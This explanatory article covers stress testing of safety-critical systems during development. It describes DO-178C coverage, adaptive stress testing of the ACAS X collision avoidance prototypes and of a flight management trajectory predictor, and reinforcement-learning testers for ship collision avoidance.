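# Stress Testing Safety-Critical Systems During Development to Find Failures and Build Confidence

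## What failure-finding tools do and how confidence testing differs from a requirements check

Stress testing a safety-critical system means running it under conditions that are likely to make it fail. A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill people or destroy property, as with aircraft collision avoidance equipment or the software that drives a car. A failure-finding tool is a program that searches for these conditions automatically. It runs the system, usually in a simulator, measures how close each run came to a failure, and uses the result to choose the next conditions. Engineers can use such a tool while they can still change the design, well before they have to show a regulator that the finished product meets its requirements.

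Requirements-based tests show that a product meets its requirements for final certification, while tests during development look for failures that the requirements-based tests miss. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction in describing work on a commercial flight management system, the computer that guides an aircraft along its route. The work used adaptive stress testing (AST), which applies reinforcement learning to search a simulator for the most likely failures. The paper concludes that AST is suitable for "confidence testing during development".

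Confidence testing is testing during development that looks for failures the requirements-based tests do not cover. The term is not statistical, and Moss and colleagues attach no confidence level to it, such as "95% sure that the failure rate is below one in a million". How much statistical confidence the testing can justify after engineers have repaired the failures it found is a separate and harder question.

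### Requirements-based testing under DO-178C

In civil aviation, the requirements check usually follows DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepts it as one way to show that airborne software complies with the airworthiness regulations. The FAA's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), still listed as active, allows manufacturers to propose another way, but those that choose DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects.

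Safety specialists first assess what could go wrong with the aircraft, derive requirements for each subsystem and then for its software, and give the software a level from A to E according to how bad its failure could be. Level A is for software whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing. The level determines how much work is required. Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* counts 66 objectives at Level A and 28 at Level D under the previous edition, DO-178B. Developers write tests from the requirements, so that each test traces back to the requirement it checks, and then measure how much of the code those tests ran.

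To see how the coverage measure works, suppose a line of code sounds a warning if the aircraft is below 1,000 feet and the landing gear is up. At Level C, every statement in the program must run at least once, so one test, low with the gear up, is enough. At Level B, every decision must come out both true and false, so the developers add a test in which the warning stays silent. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), meaning the tests must show each condition changing the outcome on its own. That takes three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. Level D does not require developers to measure this coverage.

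Holloway explains in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that MC/DC was a compromise. The committee behind the standard wanted to explore all the logic of Level A software but recognised that trying every combination was impractical. Ten conditions make 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can be met with eleven tests.

Coverage is a check on the tests. Code that they never reach suggests a missing test or an unrequested function. High coverage doesn't reveal missing requirements, however, and here DO-178C relies on an assumption. As Holloway explains, if the requirements already include everything needed for safety, then software that meets them is safe. The standard leaves it to others to make the requirements complete. Rushby more bluntly calls DO-178B a standard about correctness, not safety.

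### A program that passes every test and still fails

Adding a second requirement to the landing gear warning gives an invented example of what testing can miss. Altimeters sometimes produce a spurious reading, so whenever the reading jumps by more than 200 feet from one sample to the next, the software must ignore the altimeter for five seconds and use the last good value. The warning is based on whichever altitude the software is using at the time. The developers test a single jump, and the software holds the old altitude for five seconds, then resumes using the altimeter. They also run the three warning tests. All the tests pass, every line of code has run, and each condition has been shown to affect its decision.

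If a loose connector causes a jump every four seconds during a descent, each jump resets the timer to five seconds, and the altitude in use stays frozen at 1,400 feet. The aircraft descends through 1,000 feet with its wheels up, and no warning sounds. Coverage analysis finds no untested code, because the same line sets the timer each time. The software also meets both requirements, since no requirement covers jumps that recur during a descent.

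Real software has failed in a similar way. Rushby names one accident that investigators would probably attribute to software, the in-flight upset of an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Western Australia, in 2008. Logic that should have rejected gusts in the angle-of-attack readings let faulty values through. According to Rushby, problems with certified flight software always stem from flawed requirements, and unexpected interactions after the initial failure make them worse. Graydon and Holloway are more cautious in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, finding some evidence that defects in requirements matter more than defects in implementation. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) warn that ship subsystems that each work correctly can still cause failures when they interact.

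Aviation software still has a good safety record, but it is hard to tell why. Graydon and Holloway think that little is known about whether standards of this kind work. Aircraft makers also test the assembled system extensively in ways that they don't count towards certification. Rushby suspects that much of the real assurance may come from this testing, but admits that he doesn't know. If he is right, a tool that improves this testing, which falls outside the requirements check, is worth having.

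The requirements check is also harder to apply to neural networks. Developers cannot trace the millions of numbers inside a network to requirements as they can lines of ordinary code, and running every line of the code that multiplies those numbers establishes very little. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

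### What the tool needs in order to search

Failure-finding tools mostly treat the system under test as a black box, meaning that the tester can run and observe it without using its inner workings. Sometimes the maker keeps those workings secret. More often they are too complex to reason about, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. A simulator supplies the weather, other traffic, sensor errors and other conditions the system would meet in use. The simulator need not be a black box, and in AST it cannot be entirely one, because AST needs the probability of each simulated condition.

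In Corso and colleagues' notation, *x* is a sequence of disturbances, such as the times and sizes of the altimeter jumps. The simulator and the system together turn *x* into *f*(*x*), a history of what happened. A safety property, ψ, defines what must never occur in that history. An *x* for which *f*(*x*) violates ψ is a counterexample, a specific and repeatable failure.

A test oracle is the rule that decides whether a run passed or failed. For the gear warning, it could require the alarm to sound within six seconds of the aircraft's true altitude falling below 1,000 feet with the gear up. The simulator holds the true altitude, so the oracle can catch the frozen reading even though no software requirement mentions it. A search can find failures outside the requirements because the oracle checks a property of the aircraft and its surroundings together, while a software requirement covers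 only what one program does with its inputs. In the flight management experiment, the oracle was a ten-foot limit on the difference between two figures for the length of a turn. A person still has to choose the property, and a search for late warnings will miss false ones.

If failures are rare, drawing disturbances at random wastes most of the runs. The tool therefore needs a miss distance, which measures how close a run came to failing. For the six-second rule, a natural choice is six seconds minus the warning's delay. One badly timed jump can delay the warning by up to five seconds, leaving a margin of one second. Two jumps four seconds apart can delay it by nine seconds, which brings the margin to minus three seconds, a failure. Because the single jump scores one second and an undisturbed descent scores six, the scores direct the search toward more jumps near 1,000 feet. If the oracle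 returned only "pass" for these two runs, the search could not distinguish them.

### Three tasks for a search

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks, and Sitorus and colleagues still use the same division in 2026.

Falsification searches for any failure, meaning any *x* for which *f*(*x*) violates ψ. A counterexample shows that the system can fail under the simulated conditions and gives the engineer a concrete case to work on, but it doesn't show whether that case will ever arise. For example, a tool that is free to choose any *x* may return a case with forty jumps in a minute from a connector that has never produced two in a minute.

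Most-likely failure analysis adds a model of the surroundings, *p*(*x*), which gives the likelihood of each sequence of disturbances *x*. The aim is to find the most likely sequence that leads to failure. For the gear warning, that would probably be two jumps a few seconds apart, just as the aircraft nears 1,000 feet. If the model is sound, an engineer can see which failure to worry about first. Experts set the model's numbers by judgement or fit them to data.

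Failure probability estimation asks how often the system will fail:

P(fail) = E[1{*f*(*x*) violates ψ}]

The term in braces is 1 when a run fails and 0 when it does not, and E is its average over disturbances that occur as often as *p* says they do. Acceptance and certification require this number, and neither of the other tasks supplies it. A thousand separate failure scenarios, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, add up to a failure probability of one in a thousand, even though the most likely of them looks negligible. An engineer also cannot estimate the probability from the share of a tool's runs that fail, because the tool steers towards failure. Importance sampling corrects for this by drawing samples from another distribution *q*, in which dangerous conditions are more common, and multiplying each result by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) before averaging.

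The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely *p* matches what testers call the operational profile, which is how often different conditions occur in real use. If *p* leaves out loose connectors, for example, the estimate will leave out the failures they cause.

### What formal proof can do instead

A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. In formal verification, an engineer describes the system in a mathematical model, and a model checker or theorem prover can either produce a failure or prove that the model has none. DO-178C has a supplement for formal methods, so such a proof can count towards certification.

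The gear warning would be easy to verify formally. A descent sampled ten times a second for a minute, with a jump or no jump at each sample, has 2<sup>600</sup> possible histories, but a model checker can treat all histories that leave the timer and the altitudes in the same state as one. This grouping stops being enough as systems grow. Corso and colleagues observe that formal verification often has difficulty with large problems because it has to consider every possible execution. Engineers can prove properties of small neural networks from their weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large. Sitorus and colleagues also say that simulation scales better than formal verification but is not exhaustive.

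A proof also holds only for the model. If the engineer's model allows one altimeter jump per flight, the proof will succeed, but the loose connector will still defeat the warning. A simulator can have the same limitation. But for most of the large systems engineers now want to test, the practical choice is between a search and no automated check of the whole system.

### From a found failure to a changed design

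A counterexample does not improve anything until somebody acts on it. The usual steps are these:

1. Engineers reproduce the failure, which in AST means replaying the random-number seeds that determined the run.
2. They group the counterexamples that show the same fault, a judgement that, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), relies on choices specific to each application about how to represent and cluster failures.
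3. They diagnose the cause, which may lie in the code, in a requirement, or in the simulator itself.
4. They decide whether the failure matters enough to repair, and for a component such as a trajectory predictor Moss and colleagues would first run each case through a simulation of the full flight management system.
5. They change the design, and where a requirement was missing they write it, so that the requirements-based tests will cover the case from then on.
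6. They retest, and for changes to software that it has already approved the FAA expects an analysis of the change's impact to determine what they must verify again.
7. They keep the counterexample as a regression test, which they repeat after later changes to check that the repair still holds.

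## Stress testing an aircraft collision avoidance system while it was being designed

Airliners carry a computer that tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, tells the pilots to climb or descend. Today's system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). While the FAA was developing a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), it gave prototypes to a validation team from NASA, universities and research laboratories. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing* how they searched these prototypes for failures.

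### What ACAS X does

ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X that will replace TCAS on airliners, has the same inputs and outputs as TCAS. Both issue an advisory roughly 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision, giving the pilot a vertical speed to fly, such as a climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If that isn't enough, the system can call for a faster climb of 2,500 feet per minute or for a descent instead. If both aircraft carry the equipment, they exchange messages so that they don't both climb.

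TCAS chooses an advisory by following fixed rules. ACAS X looks one up in a table of numbers, which the developers optimised against a probabilistic model of the airspace, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). An engineer can read a rule and guess where it might go wrong, but this is much harder with a table. Other researchers had applied formal verification, usually to simplified models of ACAS X or to parts of it.

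Lee and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it ended in a near mid-air collision, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. No design can prevent every near mid-air collision, because sensors are noisy, pilots take seconds to respond, and the system must limit its alerts to a rate pilots will tolerate.

In the team's simulator, the sensors had no noise, and the only source of randomness was the way the pilots flew. Each second, the simulator drew their accelerations, turns and climbs from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar records of US air traffic. Pilots carried on as before for five seconds after a first advisory, or three seconds after a later one, and then complied perfectly.

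Real pilots comply less often than the simulated ones. According to FAA figures reported by The Air Current, pilots comply with 65% of advisories to climb and 70% of advisories to descend, and compliance is much lower close to the ground. A search in this simulator could never find a collision caused by a pilot who ignored the advisory altogether.

### A reward for likely failures

Let *x<sub>t</sub>* stand for what the pilots do in second *t*, and *s<sub>t</sub>* for the state of the encounter at that moment. The aim of adaptive stress testing is then to make the product

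*p*(*x*<sub>0</sub> | *s*<sub>0</sub>) × *p*(*x*<sub>1</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>) × *p*(*x*<sub>2</sub> | *s*<sub>2</sub>) × …

as large as possible among all the paths that end in a near mid-air collision. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so the team turned this aim into a reward with three parts:

- for each ordinary step, log *p*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*), the log-likelihood of what the pilots just did;
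- at the end of a run with a near collision, a fixed bonus, which is zero or more;
- at the end of a run without one, −*d*, where *d* is the miss distance, here the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.

The score uses logarithms because adding them has the same effect as multiplying the likelihoods. As an invented example, suppose the bonus is zero and *d* is measured in feet. A run of ordinary flying has log-likelihoods that add up to −20 and ends with the aircraft passing 2,000 feet apart, so it scores −2,020. A run of more unusual flying, with a total log-likelihood of −40, ends with them passing 700 feet apart and scores −740. A near collision with a total log-likelihood of −45 scores −45, while one that needs less unusual flying, with a total of −35, scores −35. These scores steer the search first towards close passes, then towards failures, and then towards more likely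 failures. A more severe failure earns no extra reward.

Distance is an imperfect measure of how close two aircraft are to a near mid-air collision. Two aircraft are closer together when one is 150 feet directly above the other than when they are level and 450 feet apart, but only the level pair is in a near mid-air collision. Moss and colleagues later changed this reward to suit flight routes.

### Steering the simulator with random seeds

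The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program. The team could run it forward one step at a time, but could not read its memory or set it to a chosen state. This made searching awkward, because a search requires going back to a promising moment and trying something different from there.

The search controls the simulator through its random numbers. A simulator computes these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The search supplies a new seed for every simulated second, which determines how the simulated pilots maneuver. To return to the twentieth second of an earlier run, the search restarts the encounter and replays the first twenty seeds. After each step, the simulator outputs the likelihood of what happened, whether a near collision occurred, and the miss distance. The search needs no other information, so engineers can use it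 with a large simulator without access to its internal state.

One drawback of seeds is that seed 1,001 bears no relation to seed 1,000, so a search that has found a good seed cannot improve on it by trying a nearby one. It can only record which seeds led to good scores, and at which points in the encounter.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search is a way of keeping that record and acting on it. The tree starts from the opening position of the encounter. Each branch is a seed, and each fork is the situation that a particular sequence of seeds leads to. Every run goes as follows:

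1. The search starts at the root and follows branches that it has tried before, favouring those with high average scores and those it has tried only a few times.
2. At some forks it adds a new, randomly chosen seed.
3. When it reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds that situation and plays out the rest of the encounter with random seeds.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average score of each branch it followed.

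In step 1, the search picks the seed with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *x*) + *c* √(log *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *x*))

where *Q* is the average score after using seed *x* in situation *s*, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to that situation, and *N*(*s*, *x*) is the number of times the search has tried the seed there. Lee and colleagues set *c* to 100. After 1,000 visits, a seed with 500 tries gets about 12 extra points and a seed with five tries gets about 118. The neglected seed therefore gets another chance unless its average is more than 106 points worse.

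The search also has to limit how often it adds seeds, or it would draw a new one each time and collect no more data on the old ones. With the team's settings, the limit after *N* visits is about 0.5 × *N*<sup>0.85</sup>. Over 2,000 runs, that allows about 320 different choices for the first second of the encounter.

The best run often comes from the random play-out in step 3, which the tree doesn't store, so the program records the best complete run separately. The engineer gets a list of up to 50 seeds that will reproduce the encounter.

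### Near collisions in a prototype

The first results are for a prototype called Run 13. The team drew 100 two-aircraft starting positions from the traffic model and allowed the search 2,000 runs on each. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100. For the three-aircraft encounters, the team spaced the aircraft evenly around a circle and pointed them at the centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds if nothing intervened. With 1,000 runs per encounter, the search found a near mid-air collision in 25 out of 100.

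The team also ran plain random simulation on two-aircraft encounters, with the same computing time as the tree search. Random simulation found no near collisions at any of the time budgets they tried, while the tree search found more as its budget grew. They did not run this comparison for three aircraft.

The 18% is not a collision rate, because the search was steering towards collisions. The search may also have missed some collisions in the other 82 encounters.

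Several failures resulted from bad timing. In one, ACAS X advised the pilot of the first aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilots' delay in responding left too little time, and the near collision occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. The aircraft had also been turning towards each other, and the first had made two vertical manoeuvres before the advisory. Lee and colleagues found that few failures had a single cause.

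Fast turns led to other failures. ACAS X has to estimate the other aircraft's motion from its distance, bearing and altitude, and a hard turn quickly cuts the time left to avoid a collision. In one case, an aircraft was turning at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other was descending fast, a combination the team considered very unlikely in practice. In other cases, a pilot manoeuvred against the advisory during the response delay before complying. ACAS X seemed to resolve most encounters of that kind, and the exceptions usually involved very aggressive flying.

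Each failure has a likelihood under the traffic model, which is 5.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> for the altitude-crossing case. This likelihood is a probability density, so it helps rank failures but is not the probability of the event. It also leaves out how likely the starting position was, because the search held that fixed. This omission matters most for the three-aircraft cases. One of them has a much higher density, 5.8 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, but that figure does not reflect how rarely three aircraft converge on one point.

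### A fault to repair and a failure to accept

That three-aircraft case exposed a fault in how the aircraft coordinate. Their messages determine which aircraft climbs and which descends, but only for one pair at a time. Suppose A is to climb and B to descend in the first pair, B is to climb and C to descend in the second, and C is to climb and A to descend in the third. Each aircraft then has one instruction to climb and one to descend. An aircraft with conflicting instructions normally stays level while the others go around it. Here all three had conflicting instructions, so they flew at the same vertical rate and converged.

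When the testers reported this problem to the ACAS X developers, the developers already knew about it, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it. Finding it is still decent evidence that the method can find real faults, since the testers had not known to look for this one.

Sudden vertical manoeuvres called for a different decision. In these encounters, two aircraft are about to pass safely at different altitudes when one abruptly climbs or dives towards the other, too late for any system to do much. Under the simulator's assumptions, a pilot in level flight takes five seconds to respond to a first advisory to climb, then about three more to reach 1,500 feet per minute. By then the aircraft has risen only about 40 feet, and it takes ten and a half seconds from the advisory to gain 100 feet.

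The designers could make ACAS X step in earlier, before anyone has done anything wrong. But it would then issue advisories in many encounters that would have ended safely, and reducing unnecessary alerts was one of the main reasons for replacing TCAS. In one set of 293,101 simulated encounters, TCAS alerted 252,656 times, counted by aircraft, and ACAS Xa 121,267 times. False alarms can also reduce safety, because an advisory only works if the pilot follows it. As The Air Current notes, nuisance alerts can wear away pilots' trust in the system over time.

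Lee and colleagues think such failures are acceptable if they are rare enough. They argue that the failures are even rarer than the model predicts, because ACAS X gives pilots an early warning of nearby traffic, which the simulator left out. A pilot who knows about another aircraft is less likely to fly into it by mistake. This argument seems right, but they don't estimate how much the warnings help. The case for accepting the failures depends on the traffic model and on this kind of judgement, so the designers would need to revisit it if pilots fly differently than assumed.

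The team reported its findings to the developers and says the findings contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. The team does not identify any design change that resulted from the search alone.

### Finding encounters where only one system fails

Engineers replacing one version of a system with another want to know whether the new version fails anywhere that the old one did not. They could run random encounters on both versions, but failures are rare, and failures of only one version are rarer still. They could also search for failures of the new version and then replay them on the old one, but the old version's behaviour would not guide the search.

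Differential stress testing searches both at once. It runs two simulators side by side, identical except for the collision avoidance system, and feeds them the same seeds. The pilots do the same things in both until the two systems issue different advisories. The reward adds up the following terms:

- the failure bonus if the system under test fails, or minus its miss distance if it does not;
- minus the failure bonus if the baseline system fails, or plus its miss distance if it does not;
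- the log-likelihoods of the steps in both simulators.

The best score therefore goes to a likely encounter in which one system fails and the other keeps the aircraft well apart. The two simulators together behave like one larger simulator that takes seeds, so the same tree search works unchanged. Once the advisories differ, however, the pilots can fly differently in each simulator even with the same seed, so part of the difference in outcome may come from the pilots.

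The team used this method on a later prototype, Run 15, with TCAS as the baseline. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters, with 3,000 runs on each, and kept the ten best paths from each encounter. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 led to a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When the team reversed the roles of the two systems, 39 paths led to a near collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X.

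Paths from the same encounter may be variations on one failure, so counting starting positions is more informative. The 28 ACAS X failures came from 10 starting positions and the 39 TCAS failures from 22. ACAS X did better by both counts, though the numbers are small.

When a new system is compared with an existing one, examples are more useful than totals because they show what the new design gave up. In one example, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. ACAS X advised it to level off too late for the pilot to comply, whereas TCAS had alerted both aircraft earlier and kept them apart. In another, two aircraft turned towards each other, and TCAS again resolved the conflict by alerting sooner. ACAS X generally waits longer to alert, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but causes some failures at high vertical speeds.

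TCAS failed in other ways. In one encounter, the aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issued its advisories just as they crossed. By the time the pilots responded, following the advisories brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and they nearly collided on the third crossing. ACAS X issued its advisories slightly earlier and did not change them. Lee and colleagues suspect this was due to its better tracking, since both systems receive the other aircraft's altitude only in steps of 25 feet and have to infer its vertical speed.

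### Estimating the collision risk separately

Separate studies, many of them at Lincoln Laboratory, estimated how much safer ACAS X was overall, which these searches could not do. They simulated very large sets of encounters and compared TCAS with the software build that the team had tested as Run 15.

| Encounter set | Number of encounters | Near collisions per 10,000, TCAS | Near collisions per 10,000, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
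|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLCEM (the radar-based traffic model) | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 410.6 | 187.3 | 54% |

ACAS Xa does better on all three, but how much better depends heavily on which encounters go into the set. Lee and colleagues were reassured that their differential search also favored ACAS Xa, but we can't tell from its counts of 39 failures against 28 whether the true reduction in risk is nearer 17% or 54%. The developers needed both the search and the large simulations, which give a rate but don't explain the failures behind it.

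### ACAS X and stress testing in 2026

ACAS X has been slow to enter service. In the 2020 revision of their paper, Lee and colleagues still expected it to be widely deployed in the near future. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) now allows large turbine-powered aeroplanes in Europe to carry ACAS Xa instead of the current version of TCAS, but AIN reported in June 2026 that nobody had yet deployed it. In the United States, only entirely new aircraft types must have it, and a product manager at ACSS, which makes collision avoidance equipment, expected it to arrive between 2035 and 2040.

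A collision between an airliner and a helicopter near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, which killed 67 people, has increased the pressure to move faster. It happened below the altitude at which TCAS is designed to stop issuing advisories. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, has since recommended ACAS X for new aircraft and for existing ones that must now carry TCAS. It also wants the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely alert at lower altitudes. In a simulation presented by the NTSB (2026), fitting the helicopter with a version of ACAS X being developed for rotorcraft cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than half, even with the airliner's altitude limit unchanged.

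Congress has focused on a different technology, ADS-B In, which lets an aircraft receive the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that House and Senate lawmakers reached a deal on requirements for it in November 2026. The two bills behind the deal had asked only for a committee or an action plan on ACAS X.

Adaptive stress testing has spread to cars and ships. One limitation of the tree search is that it starts from scratch with each new encounter. In November 2026, Sitorus and colleagues published a study of a stress tester that engineers can train once and then reuse. The tester is a neural network that sets the courses of two ships to cause a collision with a third, which has a simple collision avoidance system. That system slows the ship and turns it to starboard, but it can respond to only one threat at a time. The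 researchers knew about this weakness from the start.

Training took about five days on 64 processor cores. The network then caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations on which it had trained. Unlike the reward for ACAS X, the one Sitorus and colleagues used penalises abrupt changes of course and favours headings that intercept the other ship. The resulting tracks look plausible, but they belong to ships on hostile courses. No model of real traffic supplies likelihoods, so it is unknown how likely such encounters are at sea.

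The researchers then changed the avoidance system so that it turned the ship to port. Against this version, the same tester caused collisions in only 19 of the 100 situations. They trained the tester for the same length of time again, switching at random between the two versions, and it then caused collisions in 55 of the 100 situations against each version.

Most of the fall from 68 collisions to 19 disappeared once the tester had trained against the new version. The tester had learned to cause collisions with a ship that turns to starboard. After a design change, engineers need to retrain the tester or start a new search on the repaired system before they credit the repair for a drop in failures.

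## Searching for failures in a flight management system before certification

The trajectory predictor in a flight management system turns a flight plan into the path the aircraft will follow. Moss and colleagues searched for failures in the trajectory predictor of a commercial system still in development. The team came from Stanford, NASA and GE, and two of its members had worked on stress testing ACAS X.

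### Checking the length of a turn

The predictor takes a complete flight plan as input. The plan includes the two airports, a list of waypoints (positions the aircraft should pass on the way), the winds aloft, the aircraft's weight and a cost index, which balances the cost of fuel against the time of arrival. The predictor uses these to calculate a path of connected straight lines and circular arcs, which the guidance software uses to command the autopilot.

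The developers already tested the predictor on combinations of predefined departures, airways and arrivals, which a navigational database stores as lists of waypoints. This test is sensible because airlines fly these routes. But people design published routes with some care, so a test that uses only those routes is unlikely to include a badly built one.

Moss and colleagues looked for turns with the wrong length. The predictor outputs a length for each arc, which should equal the angle of the turn in radians multiplied by its radius. A quarter turn with a radius of 3 nautical miles should be about 4.7 nautical miles long. A run fails if the output and calculated lengths differ by more than 10 feet for any arc on the route.

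This oracle is convenient because it doesn't require working out the right path in advance, which would take a second trajectory predictor. However, a run passes even if the predictor turns the aircraft the wrong way, as long as the length of the arc is right. The team tried checking for gaps and kinks between neighbouring segments before settling on arc length.

### Scoring a complete route

The search of ACAS X stepped through an encounter one second at a time. A trajectory predictor converts the whole plan into a path at once, so it has no such steps. The team could have run it on the first waypoint, then on the first two, and so on, but so many runs would have taken too much computation.

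Instead, the search builds a route of twelve waypoints, one at a time, and runs the predictor only once, when the route is complete. Each random seed determines the wind at the next waypoint and its position relative to the last one. After running the predictor, the program calculates a score and uses it to update every choice that led to that route. The tree search otherwise works much as it did for ACAS X.

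The score depends on the miss distance

*d* = 100 log(10 / *D*)

where *D* is the largest discrepancy on the route, in feet. When *D* is exactly 10 feet, *d* is zero, and it becomes negative for a failure. In one of the failures, an arc ran about 3 nautical miles past its proper end. That is roughly 18,200 feet, so *d* = 100 log(10 / 18,200), or about −751 with natural logarithms. The logarithms must be natural, because with base 10 the worst discrepancy in the results would be six times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

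The team also changed the reward. If *p* is the likelihood of the route's waypoints and winds, the search now receives:

- nothing while the route is incomplete;
- log *p* − *d* for a complete route that does not fail;
- 100 × (log *p* − *d*) for a complete route that fails.

With ACAS X, a worse failure earned no extra reward. Here it does, because *d* keeps falling as the discrepancy grows. The following scores are for four invented routes, all with a log-likelihood of −300:

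| Discrepancy | Miss distance *d* | Result | Score |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0.17 feet | 407 | pass | −707 |
| 9 feet | 11 | pass | −311 |
| 11 feet | −10 | fail | −29,000 |
| 18,200 feet | −751 | fail | 45,100 |

The 11-foot failure scores far worse than the 9-foot near miss, even though the reward is supposed to favor failures. Multiplying by 100 raises the score only if log *p* − *d* is positive, and for a small failure it is negative. At this likelihood, a failure has to reach about 190 feet before it scores higher than an ordinary route. The search will therefore tend to avoid small arc errors, and could easily miss them if their cause differs from that of large ones. Adding a fixed bonus instead of multiplying would largely solve the problem. Moss and colleagues caution that their reward may not suit every application, but they don't discuss this effect.

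The reward also gives much more weight to severity than to likelihood, so in practice the search is closer to one for the worst failure than for the most likely one. Doubling the discrepancy adds about 69 points to log *p* − *d*, which is enough to make up for a route being 10<sup>30</sup> times less likely.

### Four ways to choose 5,000 routes

The simulated flights went from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The simulator placed each waypoint at a random distance and direction from the last, on average 50 nautical miles due south. An expert chose the spread of the distances and directions. The simulator drew the winds from a distribution fitted to weather observations.

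Moss and colleagues compared AST with three alternatives, giving each method 5,000 runs of the predictor. The first alternative sampled routes from the navigational database, as a stand-in for the developers' existing test. The second drew routes at random from the simulator.

The third was the cross-entropy method, an established technique for finding rare events. It draws a batch of random routes, keeps the few that come closest to failing, and adjusts its distribution so that the next batch resembles them. After several rounds, failures should be common. The method then uses importance sampling to estimate each failure's probability under the original distribution. To help this method, the team started it with an average distance between waypoints of 1 nautical mile instead of 50.

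| Method | Runs that failed | First failure | Largest discrepancy | Likelihood of failures, relative to random simulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Database routes | 0 | none | 0.16 feet | – |
| Random simulation | 5 | run 128 | 130 nautical miles | 1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | run 249 | 79 nautical miles | 4.5 × 10<sup>−161</sup> |
| AST | 4,394 | run 61 | 159 nautical miles | 13.1 |

The discrepancies in this table are the published miss distances converted back into lengths. The predictor's worst error on 5,000 published routes from the database was about two inches, but on the simulated routes all three methods found arcs that were wrong by tens of nautical miles or more.

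The cross-entropy method did poorly despite its head start. It settled on a group of routes that mostly passed, and on average its routes were further from failing than random ones.

AST found failures in 88% of its runs, and random simulation in 0.1%. This is strong evidence that AST is good at finding more failures once it has found one. The evidence that it finds the first one sooner is much weaker, because the table gives only one search per method, and the tree search behaves much like random simulation until it has some scores to use. Random simulation finds a failure about once in 1,000 runs, so its first could easily have come at run 30 or run 2,000. AST's worst failure was only about 20% larger than the worst of the five from random simulation.

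### Thousands of near-copies

Many of the 4,394 failing runs have the same cause, so there are fewer defects than failing runs. In these runs, the simulator placed two identical waypoints in a row. Duplicates don't always cause a failure, because the positions of the surrounding waypoints also matter. Some failures that only AST found involved waypoints that were close together but not identical. In the failure with the 3-nautical-mile error, they were about 486 feet apart. All of these failures could come from one weakness in how the predictor draws a turn between two very close points.

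Once the search had found a failure, its scoring did little to steer it toward different ones. A severe failure scores tens of thousands of points, while the bonus for revisiting neglected seeds never exceeds about 30 points with the team's settings, so the search almost always chooses a branch that leads to a failure. The program also inserts the best seed it has found so far halfway through its random play-outs. According to Moss and colleagues, this helps it find failures sooner, but it also repeats whatever made the earlier route fail.

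An engineer would probably rather have three or four short failing routes than 4,394 of them. The engineer could shorten a failing route by deleting waypoints one at a time for as long as it still fails. Once the cause is known, the engineer could also forbid waypoints that are close together and search again, since any remaining failure must have a different cause. The team reports neither step.

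Moss and colleagues define the figures in the likelihood column as one log-likelihood divided by another, but the figures only make sense as ratios of the likelihoods themselves. The log-likelihoods are negative numbers in the hundreds. Dividing −400 by −300 gives a figure above one for the less likely route, yet Moss and colleagues take figures above one to mean higher likelihood. And if 4.5 × 10<sup>−161</sup> were a ratio of logarithms, the cross-entropy method's failures would have a likelihood of almost exactly one, but the researchers describe that likelihood as very low.

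So AST's failures were about 13 times as likely as those from random simulation, which is a small advantage. Each route depends on 48 random numbers, four for each waypoint, so two routes drawn at random will often differ in likelihood by a factor of 100. A factor of 13 could be due to chance, since there were only five failures from random simulation to compare against.

### Are the routes too strange to matter?

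The simulated routes don't look much like real flights. San Francisco and Los Angeles are about 290 nautical miles apart, while twelve steps of 50 nautical miles add up to 600. The failure with the 486-foot gap happened more than 100 nautical miles out over the Pacific. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that failures may be common in their results because of how they built the simulator. A developer could reasonably object that no airline would fly such a route.

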